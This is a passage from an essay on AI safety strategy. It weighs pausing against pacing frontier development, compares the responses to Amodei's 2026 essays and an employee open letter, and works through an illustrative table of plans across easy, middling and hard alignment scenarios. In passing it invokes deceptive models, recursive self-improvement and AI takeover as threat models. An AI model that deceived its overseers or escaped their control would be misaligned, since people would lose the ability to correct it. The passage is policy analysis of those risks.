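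The ambitious version of interpretability may also have been abandoned too soon. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers were wrong to conclude from the evidence that networks pack unrelated ideas together arbitrarily. When researchers first studied an old image model, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. With some ordinary design improvements, and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Understanding individual neurons is still a long way from proving that a large model isn't deceptive. But if Cammarata is right, two leading teams gave up on full understanding just as it was becoming more feasible. Nanda's argument shows that nobody should rely on interpretability alone, but it doesn't rule out some people continuing to pursue the ambitious version.

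### Pause or race

In January 2026, Amodei criticised people who had called for extreme action on AI without the evidence to justify it. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) lists avoiding "doomerism" among its rules for discussing AI's risks. By September he had decided that the industry had to slow down. One reason he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. He still opposes a pause, though someone who thinks the only options are a pause and a race would probably conclude that he had changed sides.

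The same misunderstanding affected *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from July 2026. It now has 1,171 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, slightly more than on the day it came out (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The letter says that society "may need the option to buy time", but that no company or country wants to slow down alone. It therefore asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research.

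The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. But ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the signers had urged the government to slow AI development. This confuses asking for a way to slow down with asking for a slowdown. Some signers do want to slow down now, and Leo Gao of OpenAI says so in a comment published with the letter. But people who disagreed about a slowdown could all sign the letter.

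Pausing and pacing are different policies. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes Daniel Eth's comparison with a car, in which pausing means stepping on the brakes and pacing means not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour, at least until somebody can turn the engine off. The rocket engine stands for AI that designs better AI. An introduction to the Institute for Progress's articles on pacing calls limits on such AI the biggest question in the debate, and "pause or race?" leaves that question out.

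In his November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster, arguing that people can change the odds. He calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he thinks companies can build it safely. But he would require AI developers to assess risks, accept outside tests and audits, and give independent evaluators the access that employees have. He also wants governments to be able to control the pace of development. He would set a speed limit on AI self-improvement, under which a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

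Some critics think this is far too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should stay free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm. But he says Amodei has to assume that competent operations and moderate caution will make the risks acceptable, and he calls Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate".

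Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that an unregulated race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. That self-interest is a good reason for governments to check the details of the plan, though the proposal could still be right.

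Other critics doubt that there is an emergency. Scientific American described an earlier Anthropic proposal as a call for a pause. In the article, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said the big companies were "jumping on the ‘recursive self-improvement’ hype train". Another person said Elon Musk would never slow down. Musk has since responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, according to Karpf, but he gave up nothing by doing so.

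The best-known objections to a pause apply less clearly to pacing. Nora Belrose, one of McLean's experts, argues that a pause would force researchers to test their safety methods on weak models, could lead to a sudden jump in ability once it ended, and could drive AI research underground. Waiting two or three months between models would mostly avoid the first problem, since researchers could use that time to study the newest model. The other two problems depend on how strict the rules are and whether other countries follow them.

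Having critics on both sides doesn't make Amodei's plan right. A middle policy can combine the advantages of the policies on either side of it, or it can be expensive and still too weak to prevent a disaster.

### The case for concentrating on one plan

Some projects achieve almost nothing until they reach a certain size. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of success with 100 researchers but only 15% with 50. If the researchers split into two teams of 50 on independent projects, and one success is enough, their chance is 1 − 0.85², or about 28%, so they should all join the same project. But if a team of 50 had a 45% chance, splitting up would give them about a 70% chance, so they should split up.

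People who recommend a mix of approaches need some idea of how returns change with effort. In testing, the first few researchers probably find the most obvious faults, so each extra person adds less. In a new science of how neural networks work, by contrast, early results may be useless until somebody combines them, so halving the funding could waste nearly all the money spent.

Political attention is scarcer than research money. A legislature may pass only one major AI law in several years, and if campaigners ask for ten things, it may choose the one that companies mind least. The July letter made a single request, which is probably partly why so many employees of rival companies could sign it. Amodei's plan has five parts, and a government could adopt the risk assessments, drop the speed limit, and announce that it had dealt with AI. Campaigners with one demand avoid this problem, but have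 nothing to fall back on if they chose the wrong one.

Another argument for concentration is that individuals don't need to diversify, because a field can be diverse even if each person in it works on only one approach. A researcher who splits the week between studying neurons and drafting treaties will probably be worse at both than two specialists.

But this works only if people make different bets. Four of McLean's experts thought that many people in AI safety don't think enough for themselves, and Alex Turner was worried about "hero worship" of a few leaders. If 500 people each specialise in what the same three leaders recommend, the field has made only one bet. Someone choosing a specialism should therefore ask where one more person would help most, which may not be in the approach they think is best overall.

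Dividing the work is also much easier in research than in policy. One team can study neurons while another drafts treaties, but a government can't both allow and forbid the same training run. A pivotal act would be the most extreme case, because one decision would set policy for the whole world. Shared decisions like these require someone to compare whole plans.

### A worked choice

In the third essay of a series on solving the alignment problem, Joe Carlsmith argues that success depends on two things. The "problem profile" is how hard alignment turns out to be, which people don't know and can't change. The "competence profile" is the range of problems our civilisation could cope with, which people can change. The overall chance of avoiding failure is the probability of each problem multiplied by the chance of coping with it, added up across all the problems.

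The numbers in this example are invented. A planner thinks alignment has a 0.4 chance of being easy, a 0.4 chance of being middling and a 0.2 chance of being hard. The planner can back technical work, a slowdown, or a mix of the two, and estimates how likely each plan is to succeed at each level of difficulty.

| Plan | Easy (0.4) | Middling (0.4) | Hard (0.2) | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
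| Technical work only | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Slowdown only | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Mix | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.68 |

For the mix, the sum is 0.4 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.25, or about 0.68. This is the highest sum, although the mix is the best plan only in the middle scenario, where the planner thinks people need both good research and enough time to finish it.

If the planner treats alignment as either easy or hard, and splits the middle level's probability equally between them, easy has a probability of 0.6 and hard 0.4. The planner's estimates of each plan's chance of success at those two levels stay the same, but the slowdown now has the highest overall chance, at 0.67, compared with 0.63 for the mix and 0.59 for technical work. By the planner's original estimates, choosing the slowdown instead of the mix would lower the chance of success by about six percentage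 points.

An optimist might count all problems of middling difficulty as easy because people can probably solve them, while a pessimist might count them all as hard because people could well fail. The table below compares the results.

| Plan | Three levels | Middle split equally | Middle counted as easy | Middle counted as hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work only | 0.61 | 0.59 | **0.77** | 0.41 |
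| Slowdown only | 0.62 | **0.67** | 0.76 | **0.58** |
| Mix | **0.68** | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The optimist chooses technical work, and the pessimist chooses a slowdown. They started with identical beliefs, so they could argue for years about how dangerous AI is without finding the real cause of their disagreement. Neither would choose the mix, because with these figures one of the other plans is always better, however the probability is divided between easy and hard. A planner who leaves out the middle will therefore think that compromise is pointless.

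Merging levels doesn't always cause this problem. Let E, M and H be a plan's chances of success if alignment is easy, middling and hard, and let m be the probability that it is middling. Splitting m equally between easy and hard changes the plan's total by

m × ((E + H)/2 − M).

If a plan's middle figure is the average of its two end figures, the bracket is zero and merging the levels doesn't change the plan's total. If this is true of every plan, the planner can safely ignore the middle. In the example, the averages are 0.50 for technical work, 0.625 for the slowdown and 0.565 for the mix. If these had been the middle figures, the totals would have been 0.59, 0.67 and 0.63 with either two levels or three.

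The slowdown's real middle figure is 0.125 below its average, since this plan does little of the research that a middling problem requires, while the mix's is 0.135 above. Merging therefore overstates the slowdown's value and hides the mix's main advantage. If every plan's middle figure had been above its average by the same amount, merging would have lowered all the totals equally and left the ranking unchanged.

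The mix also wins only if it does well in the middle scenario. Its figure of 0.70 there could fall to about 0.55 before the slowdown plan matched it. Someone who thinks a mixed plan would mean too little research and a slowdown full of loopholes might give it 0.50, which would put it last. The disagreement over whether to concentrate on one plan is therefore largely about this number.

The best plan also depends on the odds. If easy and middling stay equally likely, the slowdown becomes the best plan once the chance that alignment is hard rises above about 43%. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is very hard with current methods, so they could accept the table and still reasonably prefer a slowdown. A critic would then have to dispute their odds, because they wouldn't be ignoring the middling case.

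A planner who could find out how hard alignment is before choosing would do better than any fixed plan. They would choose technical work if alignment were easy, the mix if it were middling and the slowdown if it were hard. Their overall chance would be 0.38 + 0.28 + 0.08, or 0.74, about six percentage points higher than with the mix. In this example, research into the difficulty of alignment could add at most those six points. Real research would add less, because its answers would be uncertain and might come too late.

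The table counts every success as equally good, which is itself an all-or-nothing assumption. Carlsmith separates "victory", in which people keep control and get the main benefits of superintelligence, from "costly non-failure", in which they keep control but give up some of those benefits. A permanent slowdown might lead mostly to costly non-failure. A planner who cares about the difference should multiply each chance of success by how good that success would be. The best plan could then change, and the table might need a separate column for permanent rule by a few people.

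### Plans for different levels of difficulty

In 2023, Anthropic published a statement of its views on AI safety organised around three levels of difficulty. In the optimistic case, existing methods, such as training on human feedback, would be mostly enough to prevent a catastrophe. In the intermediate case, preventing one would take a lot of scientific and engineering work. In the pessimistic case, nobody could make very advanced AI safe, and Anthropic's job would be to collect evidence of this and warn the world not to build it. The company planned to find out which case was true, and to act as though the pessimistic case might be true until it had good evidence otherwise.

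This is close to the strategy of finding out before choosing, and it doesn't rely on one level of difficulty. But it requires Anthropic to recognise the pessimistic case in time. As Karnofsky found with the risk from weapons, extensive testing can leave a company without good evidence either way. Anthropic would also lose a great deal of money if it concluded that its product should not exist.

Anthropic has since changed its policy and, as Mowshowitz noted, no longer promises to stop if going ahead would be dangerous. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the company would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, which he doesn't believe. In 2023, holding back AI development was mainly a response to the pessimistic case. Amodei now recommends slowing down even though he still thinks the problem can be solved, which is closer to the mix in the example.

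Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic is "great" if the problems are difficult but its methods can solve them. If the problems are well beyond those methods, he thinks things look grim for everyone. People who disagree about whether Anthropic is a good company may therefore agree about what it does but disagree about how hard the problems are, and so about which column of the table applies.

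The three-pillars model divides a plan into technical research on alignment, sensible decisions by developers about what to release, and coordination between developers. In this model, humanity needs a total of 100 points to avoid a catastrophe, and could get about 33 from each pillar, or 90 from one and 5 from each of the others. If somebody found a cheap and complete solution to alignment, for example, developers would need little wisdom to use it. If nobody did, governments and companies might have to hold back for decades.

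Points from one pillar can also make the others easier. If researchers could reliably tell what an AI was thinking, they would earn many technical points, and developers would find it much easier to decide what was safe to release. One of the model's hypothetical failures happens because nobody has worked on coordination. A company with a brilliant technical plan has nearly finished aligning its AI when it hears a false report that a rival is about to release one, so it releases its own too early.

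The model allows partial success on each pillar but treats the total as all-or-nothing, so everyone dies with 99 points and lives with 100. This follows from its assumption that releasing an unaligned AGI means doom, which many critics of the stark view reject. The number of points required might also change, for instance if earlier AIs helped people defend themselves or damaged the institutions people needed. The model is more useful for checking whether a plan neglects a pillar than for predicting whether the plan will succeed.

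Carlsmith's version has no fixed total. He imagines that each AI developer has a "capability frontier", the most powerful AI it has built, and a "safety range", the most powerful AI it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Progress on safety extends the range, better risk evaluation helps developers see where it ends, and restraint stops them from going past it.

He compares this to exploring a dark cave with toxic slime on some of the walls. Safety research is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a weak torch for finding it, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the slime has melted. An explorer with an excellent lamp and no torch will eventually walk into the slime. Many groups are in the cave, so one explorer's care isn't enough if another touches the slime.

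Carlsmith looks for "waystations", intermediate goals that would make the rest of the route much easier, instead of planning the whole route. His examples include a global pause, AIs that do alignment research, much better interpretability, a coalition of countries that takes safety seriously, and ways to make human researchers more capable. People can work towards many of these at once or put them in order. As Carlsmith understands it, MIRI's leaders favour a global pause first and enhanced human researchers second, partly because enhancement could take a long time.

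A strategy that aims for a waystation also needs a plan for what comes next. A pause gives people time, but they could waste it. AIs that do alignment research could produce a thousand papers a day, but people would still need a way to tell which were right. Planners can therefore test a waystation by asking what they would do after reaching it.

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that alignment is extremely hard, and objects to approaches that amount to planning to die if it is. The technical plan in the example comes close to such an approach, since it has a 5% chance of success in the hard case. But he also warns against designing everything for the worst case. If planners insisted on a plan that would work even if anybody could turn an old iPhone into a superintelligence that could easily take over, they might support a very coercive world government. That government could do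 a lot of harm if alignment turned out to be easy.
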